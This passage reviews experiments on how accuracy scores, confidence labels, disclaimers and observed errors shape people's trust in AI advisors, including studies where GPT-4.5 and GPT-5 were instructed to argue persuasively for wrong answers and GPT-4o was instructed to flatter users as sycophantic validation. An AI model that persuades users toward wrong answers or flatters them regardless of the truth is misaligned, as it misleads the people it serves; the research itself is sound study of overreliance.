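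The wording may help explain why Yin and colleagues did not find that low figures increased trust. They told participants that the model's predictions "were correct on x%" of the speed daters in earlier tests, while Lai and Tan's basic version mentioned only "an accuracy of approximately" some percentage. But the experiments also differed in other ways, including when people saw the model's answer. In the speed-dating task, people committed to their own answer first, while in the review task they saw the classifier's answer along with the review.

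In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), low accuracy figures reduced participants' reliance on GPT-4, a language model. The 545 participants read five transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person and two of them are lying. They chose a contestant in each, then saw GPT-4's choices and could keep their own or switch. The researchers had picked the transcripts so that GPT-4 was right on one, two or three of the five, and told about half the participants how many it got right. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

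| GPT-4's accuracy on the five transcripts | Switched, accuracy not disclosed | Switched, accuracy disclosed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20% | 22% | 14% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% |

These percentages are shares of all transcripts, including those where the participant and GPT-4 already agreed, so they are not comparable with Yin and colleagues' switch fraction. When participants saw no accuracy figure, they switched about equally often whether GPT-4 performed well or badly. Showing the figure significantly reduced switching when it was 20% or 40% and had no significant effect when it was 60%.

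The likely reason is that people already expected about 60%. When Bhattacharya and colleagues asked how many of the five answers GPT-4 had got right, the median guess was three, whichever set of transcripts people had seen. Other participants, who were asked before seeing any of GPT-4's answers, gave similar estimates. Figures of 20% and 40% were therefore lower than people expected.

Participants still could have made better use of the figures. Always accepting GPT-4's choices would have given 60% accuracy in the best set, but people reached only 46% when they knew the figure and 48% when they did not. On average they were about 60% confident in their own answers, although only about 37% of those answers were right, so GPT-4's 60% accuracy seemed no better than their own. In the worst set, people who knew that GPT-4 was right only 20% of the time still switched to its answer in 14% of transcripts.

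The benefit of disclosure is also less certain than the drop in switching. With the 20% advisor, people who did not know its accuracy finished about five percentage points below their initial score, while people who knew it stayed level. Yet the two groups finished with almost the same accuracy, 26% and 25%, because the uninformed group had started higher. Disclosure raised final accuracy significantly only with the 40% advisor, from 38% to 44%.

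The disclosed figure was unusually relevant because it described the five answers in front of the participant. It was also given as a count ("one of the five sets") along with the percentage, and Lai and Tan's results suggest that adding the count would make the figure easier to use. A published benchmark score usually describes other answers and comes without a count.

### Learning from outcomes and corrections

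Outside experiments, few users see a tally of a model's successes, but they occasionally learn whether it was right about a particular case. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, studied this kind of outcome feedback with 1,511 people, using another speed-dating task and a conventional machine-learning model that was 79% accurate. Participants estimated the probability that a couple would go on a second date, saw the model's estimate and revised their own. Some participants then learned the actual outcome before judging the next couple.

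The researchers measured trust by weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the model's estimate, divided by the distance between that estimate and the person's initial one. If someone starts at 40% and the model suggests 80%, moving to 60% gives a weight of 0.5 and moving to 80% gives 1. Moving past the model's estimate to 90% gives 1.25, which the researchers call overshooting. Moving away from it to 30% gives −0.25, which they call contradicting the model.

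Outcome feedback raised the average weight people gave to the model's advice in both of Ahn and colleagues' experiments, but it improved accuracy significantly in only one, and by less than it raised trust. An exploratory analysis found two changes that may explain why. Overshooting, where people moved their estimate past the model's advice, rose from 8.5% of estimates to 21.3%, and contradicting, where they moved it away from the advice, rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. Both tended to make estimates worse. Overshooting also raises the average weight, so it accounts for part of the apparent increase in trust.

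People were particularly likely to contradict the model after they had followed it on one couple and its estimate had been further from the truth than their own first estimate. That is a poor reason to reject its next estimate, because one couple's decision shows very little about how good the model is. Even if a model is right to give couples a 70% chance of a second date, about three in ten of them won't have one. Feedback of this kind makes people's trust depend on the latest case rather than on the hundreds of cases behind the accuracy figure.

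Correcting a system's mistakes can also lower people's trust in it, even when its accuracy improves. In a 2020 study, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan asked some participants to correct a simulated system that drew boxes around faces in photographs. Over three rounds, the system's accuracy improved, stayed the same or got worse, depending on the group. In all three cases, participants who made corrections trusted the system less than those who didn't, and underestimated its accuracy. The researchers suggest that people remember errors better after spending time fixing them.

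The follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), only partly supports that finding. The face detector's accuracy stayed at 80% throughout. According to the abstract, feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but in the experiment neither differed significantly between people who redrew the boxes and people who only marked each result as right or wrong. Those who redrew boxes did think that the system had changed more for the worse. Believing that the system was learning from their corrections made no detectable difference. The follow-up also reused some of the 2020 data, so it is not an independent test.

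Its clearest result is that people are bad at tracking accuracy for themselves. Participants estimated the face detector's accuracy after each round, and their estimates fell between the first round and the third, although it was right 80% of the time throughout. In two more experiments, people reviewed a simple program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. It was also right 80% of the time in every round, but estimates of its accuracy rose. Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of judgement involved. A missed face is plainly an error, whereas people can disagree about which words best show that a passage is about history, and may come to accept the program's choices. This explanation is tentative because the experiments also differed in other ways. Participants in all these studies had to judge "observed accuracy" for themselves, whereas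 Yin and colleagues' participants read it off a screen.

### Assistants that are consistently wrong

A language model can argue for its answer, which a speed-dating classifier cannot. Four preregistered experiments, whose designs and hypotheses the researchers had recorded before analysing any data, tested whether people can tell a good conversational assistant from a bad one. They appear in Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

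Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an advisor. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to argue as persuasively as possible for an answer they had assigned. During the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. The researchers recorded how often participants then adopted the advisor's answer.

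| Experiment | Advisor previously always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.5, correct answers shown, participants unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| GPT-4.5, correct answers not shown, participants unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-4.5, correct answers shown, participants confident and right | 67% | – | 21% |
| GPT-4.5, correct answers not shown, participants confident and right | 38% | – | 48% |
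| GPT-5, correct answers shown, participants confident | 90% | 55% | – |

Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation relied more on the advisor with the better record, but for those who did not, the record made no significant difference. After four conversations, people who had received no feedback followed an advisor that had been wrong every time as readily as others followed one that had never been wrong. The two middle rows of confident participants come from a single experiment that randomly assigned 420 people to receive feedback or not, which rules out the possibility that the versions with and without feedback drew different kinds of people.

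Even without feedback, people who were unsure of their answers rated the always-right advisor as making fewer mistakes than the others (3.0 compared with 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they didn't act on this difference in the last conversation. In the earlier conversations, about questions on which they felt confident, false arguments persuaded people less often than true ones. Some knowledge of the subject apparently helps people resist a wrong answer, but the experience didn't make them warier of the same advisor later.

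Even with feedback, trust based on an advisor's record can lead people to accept wrong advice. The confident participants in the third row had the right answer, but after four good pieces of advice, two-thirds of them gave it up when the advisor argued for the wrong one. Their general trust was reasonable, since the advisor had been right every time before, but it did not help them recognise the case in which the advisor was wrong.

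The last experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors who received similar instructions. GPT-5 persuaded people in 83% of conversations and humans in 65%. GPT-5 already had an advantage in the first conversation, before either had any record. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly start with high trust in these advisors and lose it when they see evidence of mistakes, rather than building it up from a low level. In the planned comparison, GPT-5's success rate rose from 83% in first conversations to 90% in the last conversation with an advisor that had always been right, but the change was not significant. However, many more of the first conversations involved true answers, which are easier to argue for. An exploratory comparison therefore used only the first conversations with the half-right advisor as its baseline. GPT-5 succeeded in 74% of those, and compared with that rate, a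 good record did help.

Conversation made advice more persuasive. In the experiment with confident participants, a one-line message giving only the advisor's answer persuaded 17% of the people who saw it, while conversations persuaded 42% of a separate group. The speed-dating and hotel-review experiments showed people predictions without any argument, so an accuracy figure may have had more influence there than it would beside a chatbot's fluent argument.

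No ordinary assistant is wrong every time, and GPT-4.5 could have answered many of these questions correctly if asked to. The experiments show how poorly people detect bad advice under extreme conditions, but do not estimate how often chatbots mislead their users. They also varied only the advisor's actual accuracy and gave participants no stated figure, so it remains unclear whether a published figure would have protected the people who received no feedback. These people would need one most because they have no other good evidence.

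### When a figure raised trust, lowered it or did nothing

Higher accuracy figures generally produced more trust than lower ones, but trust did not rise in proportion to the figure. The same figure had different effects depending on how it was worded, what people expected and what they had already seen.

| Figure and circumstances | Effect on how often people followed the system | System | Source |
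|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 95%, before use | Raised it, compared with no figure | Classifiers | Yin and colleagues |
| 60% or 70%, before use | No clear difference from no figure | Classifiers | Yin and colleagues |
| 90% rather than 60%, after the system did well in use | Raised it | Classifiers | Yin and colleagues; Rechkemmer and Yin |
| 90% rather than 60%, after the system scored 55% in use | No detectable effect | Classifiers | Yin and colleagues; Rechkemmer and Yin |
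| 50%, as a bare percentage | Raised it, compared with no figure | Linear classifier | Lai and Tan |
| 50%, explained as 5 out of 10 | No significant difference from no figure | Linear classifier | Lai and Tan |
| 20% or 40%, with a count | Lowered it, compared with no figure | GPT-4 | Bhattacharya and colleagues |
| 60%, with a count | No significant difference from no figure | GPT-4 | Bhattacharya and colleagues |

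Expectations can explain much of this pattern. Bhattacharya and colleagues' participants expected an accuracy of about 60%, and a stated figure of 60% did not change their behaviour. In the speed-dating task, people who saw no figure behaved like those who saw 60% or 70%, perhaps because they had assumed a similar accuracy. A figure that people understand may raise trust when it is higher than they expected and reduce it when it is lower. The result for Lai and Tan's bare 50% figure does not fit this explanation, but their participants seem not to have understood the figure. Only Bhattacharya and colleagues asked people what they expected, so the explanation is a conjecture for the other experiments.

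Only two of the findings in this group of experiments have similar results in studies of language models. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that disclosed accuracy affects reliance on GPT-4's answers, though these were fixed guesses and people did not converse with the model. Jones and colleagues found that observed accuracy affects reliance on GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in conversation, provided that people learn the right answers. The results on frequency wording, conflicts between stated and observed accuracy, and overshooting after feedback all come from experiments with simpler systems.

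If expectations matter this much, the older results may not apply directly to current models. People who assume an assistant is right about 60% of the time should find 88% reassuring. A city official who has used a good chatbot for a year and rarely noticed a mistake may expect something closer to 100%, so the same 88% could make them trust it less.

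## Confidence figures, warnings and disclaimers beside the answers

A change in users' trust does not necessarily lead to better reliance on individual answers. An 88% score might change a clerk's trust in a model, but it doesn't show which 12 of every 100 drafts are faulty. People who know only a model's average accuracy often fail to get even the limited benefit that figure offers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants read that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. They answered 37.0% of the questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. If the AI did as well on these questions as it had before, they would have scored about 76% by copying every answer.

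Some designers therefore attach a confidence figure to each answer. Others keep a warning or disclaimer about the system's general failings in view while people read.

### What a confidence figure can add

A confidence figure is an estimate of the chance that a particular answer is right. An AI's confidence is calibrated if these estimates match how often its answers are right. For example, about 80 of every 100 answers marked 80% sure should be right. If only 65 are right, the AI is overconfident, and if 90 are right, it is underconfident. Calibrated confidence is a property of the system, unlike calibrated trust, which also depends on the person.

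Confidence figures can be calibrated and still be useless. An AI that is right 80% of the time could mark every answer 80% sure and be calibrated, but its users would learn only its average accuracy. The figures need to vary between answers. Suppose an AI that advises a clerk on housing allowances marks half its answers 96% sure and the other half 64% sure, and both figures are accurate. If the clerk alone would be right 70% of the time in each half, they should follow the AI in the first half and use their own answers in the second. They would then get 48 + 35 = 83 decisions right out of 100, three more than by following the AI every time. If the AI wrongly marked the weaker half 80% sure, the clerk would follow it there too and get only 80 right.

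Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, describe three ways to get confidence figures from a language model. Developers can use the probabilities the model assigned to each word it wrote, ask the model to state a percentage, or put the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. The figures are often too high, even for wrong answers.

### Accurate and inaccurate confidence

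Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how much it matters whether an AI's stated confidence is accurate. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants solved each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on ten puzzles (50%), compared with about 26% for people working alone in a pilot study. The label matched the AI's accuracy on eight puzzles (high for a right answer or low for a wrong one), was reversed on seven, and was medium on five.

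Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with suitable labels and by 2 points on those with misleading ones. When their first answer was wrong, they mostly accepted correct advice labelled high and mostly rejected correct advice labelled low. When their first answer was right, they usually kept it against wrong advice, but were more likely to give it up if the advice was labelled high.

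These labels were much more informative than ordinary confidence figures. When a calibrated AI reports 90% confidence, it is still wrong one time in ten, but Fregosi and colleagues counted a label as calibrated only if it suited that particular answer. Such a label effectively marks which answers are right, so the 20-point gain is probably close to the most that confidence labels could achieve on these puzzles. The suitable and misleading labels also appeared on different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so the puzzles themselves may explain some of the gap.

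Nobody told participants that some labels were misleading, but they rated advice with suitable labels slightly more useful than advice with misleading ones (2.21 compared with 2.09 on a four-point scale). The researchers suggest that people partly sensed the mismatch. The level of confidence made a bigger difference, with ratings averaging 2.48 for high-confidence advice and 1.87 for low.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people whether an AI's confidence was too high, too low or about right. The 126 participants chose which of three cities each photograph showed, and could revise their answers after seeing the AI's. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

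| Average confidence shown | Share of advice adopted | Gain in accuracy (points) | Participants who noticed the mismatch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 | 29% |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 | – |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 | 26% |

Most people who saw confidence figures that were too high or too low thought the figures were about right. A gap of ten points is hard to detect without learning the correct answers, which participants did not.

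In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or neither, and showed them during practice which of its answers were right. About three-quarters of those with a badly calibrated AI now recognised the problem. But people also lost trust in the answers themselves, which were still right 70% of the time. Ideally, they would have adjusted only the confidence figures, for example by subtracting ten points from each if the AI was ten points overconfident. People using the overconfident AI followed less of its wrong advice but rejected more of its right advice, and their overall results did not significantly improve.

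Confidence figures from a real language model were less effective than Fregosi and colleagues' labels. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Four of the answers were right. Participants could check them by following links or searching the web. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on the words the model was less sure of. None of these formats significantly changed accuracy, which was 66% without uncertainty information and between 62% and 65% with it.

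The formats changed how people worked. Shading uncertain words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, and the increase did not differ measurably between right and wrong answers. People who saw scores for each reasoning step followed fewer links and did fewer searches, perhaps because they took the scores as a sign that the steps had already been checked. The study deliberately used the model's figures without selecting accurate ones, so more accurate figures might have helped more.

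The wording of a warning can also affect users' reliance on answers. Villavicencio and colleagues describe earlier work by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

People may follow a model's recommendation even when they are shown that its confidence is very low. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, asked 175 adults to tell similar animals apart and to judge which of two photographs showed more people. For some questions, participants could or had to watch short videos about the model's design, training data, accuracy and output for that question. Some of the wrong animal recommendations were close to guesses, because the model had given both animals low and nearly equal probabilities. Participants who watched the video showing these probabilities were not significantly more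 likely to reject such recommendations and, if anything, followed them slightly more often. Those who knew more mathematics and machine learning tended to become more sceptical after watching and the others less so, but most of these differences could have been due to chance.

Confidence had a strong effect in some experiments and little in others, including Rechkemmer and Yin's on speed dating. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, found that confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer, and that its effect depended on the quality of the explanation. Fregosi and colleagues' participants saw little besides an answer and a label. Users who also read several paragraphs of fluent medical reasoning may give a confidence figure less weight.

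### Warnings, disclaimers and known limitations

A warning about a whole system might make people more careful with every answer, though it cannot show which answers are wrong. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. In this preregistered experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the person's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

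One group saw no banner. The others saw one above the chat throughout the conversation. The mildest banner said only that the chatbot was AI and not human. A stronger one warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The strongest added that this behavior had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The two stronger ones slightly lowered reported trust, by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations for trust in the chatbot's morals and by 0.11 for trust in its performance. People who saw the stronger banners also rated the chatbot as less objective and said they were less likely to use it again. But they were about as sure that they had been in the right as people who saw no warning, and about as willing to apologise or make amends.

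The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. With the strongest warning, people's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.11 drop in performance trust, although only the drop in trust was statistically significant. The true drop in that belief could plausibly be as large as 0.20, and the researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 would be big enough to matter. The result for making amends is firmer, because the strongest warning had almost no effect and the data rule out an increase of 0.15. These were all answers to survey questions, and nobody checked whether participants later apologised.

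Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that flattery works by making people feel understood and cared for, a feeling that none of the banners changed. Jones and colleagues' transcripts of their persuasive advisors fit this idea. Advisors that flattered participants in their first message were more likely to win them over, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so they could not establish that it was the cause.

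Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, studied ordinary disclaimers, such as a note that information "may be inaccurate or incomplete". The 52 participants, mostly men and mostly highly educated, gave 378 sets of ratings to short passages about finance, medicine and AI. Average trust was 3.94 out of 5. Making the disclaimer bold or moving it to the top did not significantly change how much people said it had influenced them, though a sample this small could easily miss a modest effect.

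The influence ratings are also questionable, because people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, nearly as high as the 3.23 to 3.40 from people who saw one. Some participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one wrote that it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. A disclaimer could therefore increase trust, but a few comments cannot show how often this happens.

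Other experiments have had better results. *PaperTrail* (2026), which presents a tool for checking AI answers about research papers, cites one in which simple disclaimers that stayed on screen were effective. In the same work, marking uncertain words reduced overreliance, but it often took people more time and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance.

Showing users how a system fails is more specific than giving them a disclaimer. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) recruited 418 laypeople in the UK to assess an AI that looks for skin cancer in close-up photographs. Before starting, one group saw that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction. This group also saw one confident and one unconfident prediction. Other groups saw only confident examples, only unconfident ones, one of each, or none.

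Participants then rated 15 predictions. Those who had seen the demonstration rated individual predictions differently from those who had seen no examples. After adjusting for prior trust in AI, however, the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups' scores on a general trust questionnaire. People who saw one confident and one unconfident example without the demonstration did not differ significantly from either group, so the demonstration may have added little. The researchers also found no evidence that participants' ratings became better calibrated over the 15 cases.

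Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the information they received beforehand. They measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's actual performance, often on the cases that person had seen. The choice of cases explained about 31% of the variation in this distance for case-by-case trust, and the information given beforehand added about 3%. Part of this difference arises because the AI performed better on some sets of cases than on others, so the distances would have varied between sets even if everyone had given identical ratings. In the ratings themselves, the cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the information given beforehand added 5.4%.

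### When reported trust and behaviour diverge

In several of these experiments, participants' reported trust in the AI did not match how often they took its advice. In Li and colleagues' first experiment, the three groups reported similar trust, but the share of advice they adopted varied between 40% and 70%. After learning that an advisor had been wrong in all four previous conversations, Jones and colleagues' participants rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of those who were unsure of their own answer took its advice in the fifth.

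*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) compared reported trust with behaviour more directly. In the study, 300 people imagined working in a university support office and predicted whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI also gave a prediction for each student and was wrong about four of them. Participants then filled in a standard trust questionnaire.

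The correlation between reported trust and how often people agreed with the AI was 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in reported trust therefore accounted for only about 6% of the differences in agreement. People who felt they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI but followed it just as often.

Half the participants had to make their own prediction before seeing the AI's. This had reduced overreliance in an earlier study, but it increased overreliance in this one. It had no overall effect on reported trust, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the increase.

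Trust and behaviour could still be closely related despite the weak correlation, because each person made only 15 decisions. Even if everyone had exactly the same tendency to agree, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points in their agreement rates. The actual standard deviation was 12.5, and no questionnaire could correlate strongly with agreement rates this noisy.

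*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, reports a higher overall correlation of 0.425 between trust and following the AI's recommendations. But it also reports a negative correlation between trust and agreement within each of its three groups, which is difficult to reconcile with the overall figure.

Suresh and colleagues recorded only whether people followed the recommendations, because they considered this a more direct measure of behaviour than reported trust. Their results also give a reason to be careful with self-reports. They asked participants to rate their own knowledge of machine learning and then tested it. More people in the lowest-scoring group called themselves experts than in either of the other two groups, although the lowest-scoring group was the largest. Ventura and colleagues found that ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were almost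 interchangeable, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.93, so their participants may not have understood the questions as the researchers intended.

A study that measures trust only by questionnaire can show whether a score or a warning changes people's opinion of a system, but not whether it helps them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. It can also miss an effect, since some signals, including certificates, may change behaviour without changing reported trust. Raees and Papangelis reviewed studies that measured reliance on both right and wrong advice, and found that the interventions helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

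### What questionnaires can capture

Measures of behaviour can mislead too. Spillner and colleagues point out that people who often reach the same conclusions as an AI will have a high agreement rate even if they consider it untrustworthy. The researchers recommend measuring both trust and behaviour where possible.

People's ratings sometimes also reveal knowledge that they do not act on. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants who never learned the correct answers rated the always-wrong assistant as less persuasive and more deceptive than the always-right one, although they followed both about equally. Their final answers alone would have suggested that they noticed no difference.

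The best argument for questionnaires is that experiments on single answers leave out the decision to adopt a system. Participants typically receive the AI's advice whether they want it or not, and cannot cancel a subscription or refuse to sign a contract. The city official decides whether to adopt a system before the clerk sees any drafts, and general trust in the supplier's model could well determine that decision. Spillner and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider users' perceptions when they want to know whether people will accept a system.

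Ibrahim and colleagues' warnings reduced people's stated likelihood of returning to the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations, which may have been their most useful effect. If people acted as they said they would, fewer would be exposed to the flattery, even if it remained just as persuasive to those who came back.

People sometimes use systems they distrust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes interviews with students who considered AI unreliable and used it anyway. One complaint was that it was "terrible at math", but no other help was available at two in the morning.

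## Whether a score carries over to the reader's own task

The city official needs a model to write letters, but the score they have comes from multiple-choice questions. To rely on that score, they have to assume that a model that does well on the test will also write good letters. Employers make the same assumption about applicants with good exam results, and it usually works well for them.

### Treating the model like a person

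If an AI model gets a top mark in an advanced school chemistry exam, people expect it to handle many other chemistry tasks, as a student with that mark could. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) call this "anthropomorphic generalization" in *Large Language Models*.

Exams for people can be short because examiners know what nearly every candidate can already do. A bar exam doesn't check whether candidates can copy a date from one page to another, since almost anyone who could pass can do that. A language model that passes might still fail at such a simple task. Ludwig and colleagues cite an older model that could reliably calculate (9/5)x + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not (7/5)x + 31, which is no harder for a person.

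*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) compared how ChatGPT 3.5 and people did on 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT solved 82% of them and people solved 67%, but the problems that people found hard were no harder than the others for ChatGPT. Participants who predicted ChatGPT's answers still expected it to do worse on those problems, though the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's answers. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed a problem that people find easy than after it failed one that people find hard.

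In a second experiment, 117 people repeatedly assigned problems to a human or an AI and saw whether each was solved. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to assign easy problems to humans and hard ones to the AI. After 60 rounds, 34% of participants were still assigning every problem to the AI when it had a name and a human-like manner, compared with 15% when it was presented as a "black box". Some people apparently reasoned that an AI that was better than humans at hard problems must also be better at easy ones.

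*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf, and their average predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

A more recent experiment found less projection. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on simple diagrams lowered bids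 by about a cent more than errors on complex ones, but the difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that people may accept a tool that fails in ways a human wouldn't if the pattern is easy to learn. The pattern was fairly easy to see in this experiment because the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty.

### Why a more capable model can do worse

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people using a model's answer to one question to judge how it would do on another. The questions came from 79 tasks, 57 of them from MMLU. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers use the term "human generalization function" for the rule that connects the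 answer people saw to their new estimate.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one did not change people's estimates of how it would do on the other. So the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used more of those. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that did not, BERT identified which was which about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple method that used only whether the model's first answer was right. This means people's inferences follow a pattern. BERT predicts, for instance, that a wrong answer about chemistry will probably affect what people expect on a question about metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom will hardly affect what they expect in arithmetic.

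People decide which tasks to give a model based on what they have seen it do, so a model that is better on every test question can be worse in use. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. A user who tries both might correctly conclude that A is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly conclude that B is good at all mathematics and give it single-variable problems it can't solve.

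| | Questions the user gives it | Right | Wrong | Net value if a mistake costs half a point | Net value if a mistake costs two points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Model B | 30 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 0 |

B's extra right answers make it the better choice unless mistakes do serious harm. In that case, the user would have been better off with A, even though B can answer everything that A can.

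Vafa and colleagues then looked for this effect in eight real models, using BERT's estimates of what people would believe. They scored each model from 0 to 1 by how well those beliefs matched its actual answers. GPT-4 ranked first, with 0.569, when right and wrong answers counted equally, but last, with 0.379, when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one. Alpaca, a much weaker model, ranked first under that second weighting, with 0.392.

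That reversal is weaker evidence than the example. The gap is only 0.013, and it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and estimated beliefs. Because the score weights wrong answers so heavily, it mostly measures how much people would doubt a model's wrong answers, and it gives no credit for making fewer mistakes. GPT-4's errors were perhaps slightly harder to anticipate, but its users would not necessarily have encountered more of them. All eight models are also several generations old.

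*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) is a partial follow-up. In this preregistered experiment, 240 people used one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and its accuracy differed between the three. Participants carried some of their expectations from one task to the next. Those who ended one task believing the AI was 10 percentage points more accurate than others did began the next expecting 3 to 4 points more. Within each task, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as the evidence justified. The experiment did not compare stronger and weaker models, so it does not test the reversal.

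Participants in all these experiments saw a system's individual successes and failures. Readers of a published score usually see only the total, so they rely even more on their own assumptions about where the system fails.

### The same task in a different mix

A score can also mislead a reader who applies it only to the kind of work that was tested. Suppose a model assesses claims for housing allowances and is right in 95% of routine cases and 50% of hard ones. An evaluator tests it on real claims, 80% of them routine, and reports that it is 86% accurate. A city office handles simple claims through an online form and sends the rest to staff, so only 30% of the cases they give the model are routine. The published score is correct for the evaluator's mix of claims, but staff who expect 86% accuracy on their own cases will get 63.5%.

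A clerk who gets 70% of these cases right without help should ignore the model by default. A second model that does slightly worse on the test can also be the better one for the clerk's mix of cases.

| | Routine cases | Hard cases | Score on the test (80% routine) | Accuracy in the office (30% routine) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First model | 95% | 50% | 86.0% | 63.5% |
| Second model | 88% | 75% | 85.4% | 78.9% |

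An office that knew both models' results for each type of case could work this out by weighting each result by how often that type comes up in its own caseload. It would also have to sort its cases as the evaluator did. Dreyfuss and Raux's results suggest that staff may sort them wrongly if they judge a case's difficulty by how hard they find it themselves, as they naturally would.

### One success and repeated success

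The tasks that current models get wrong still differ from the ones people get wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people can answer quickly, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models' least accurate categories included counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. Across 19 categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so models tended to do worse in the categories where people did better.

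The benchmark's 544 questions form 136 families of four. The questions in a family require the same skill and reasoning but differ in details such as names or layout. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, which takes 16 right answers. That estimate averaged 86% for the same five models.

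A model's score falls when it is counted by family, because one mistake in 16 tries fails the whole family. The size of the fall depends on how the mistakes are spread across families. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its mistakes had been scattered at random, it would have passed about 70% of families, but it passed 92.4% because it kept failing the same few questions. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on families.

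Failing one question in a family was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had a failure on only one of the four questions. An official who tests one letter of each type could therefore easily miss the version that the model gets wrong.

The number of faulty letters in a large batch depends on the single-try rate, however the faults are distributed. The stricter figure, consistency, matters more when the city has to decide whether it can stop checking a certain type of letter, or when a job has many steps and one mistake ruins it.

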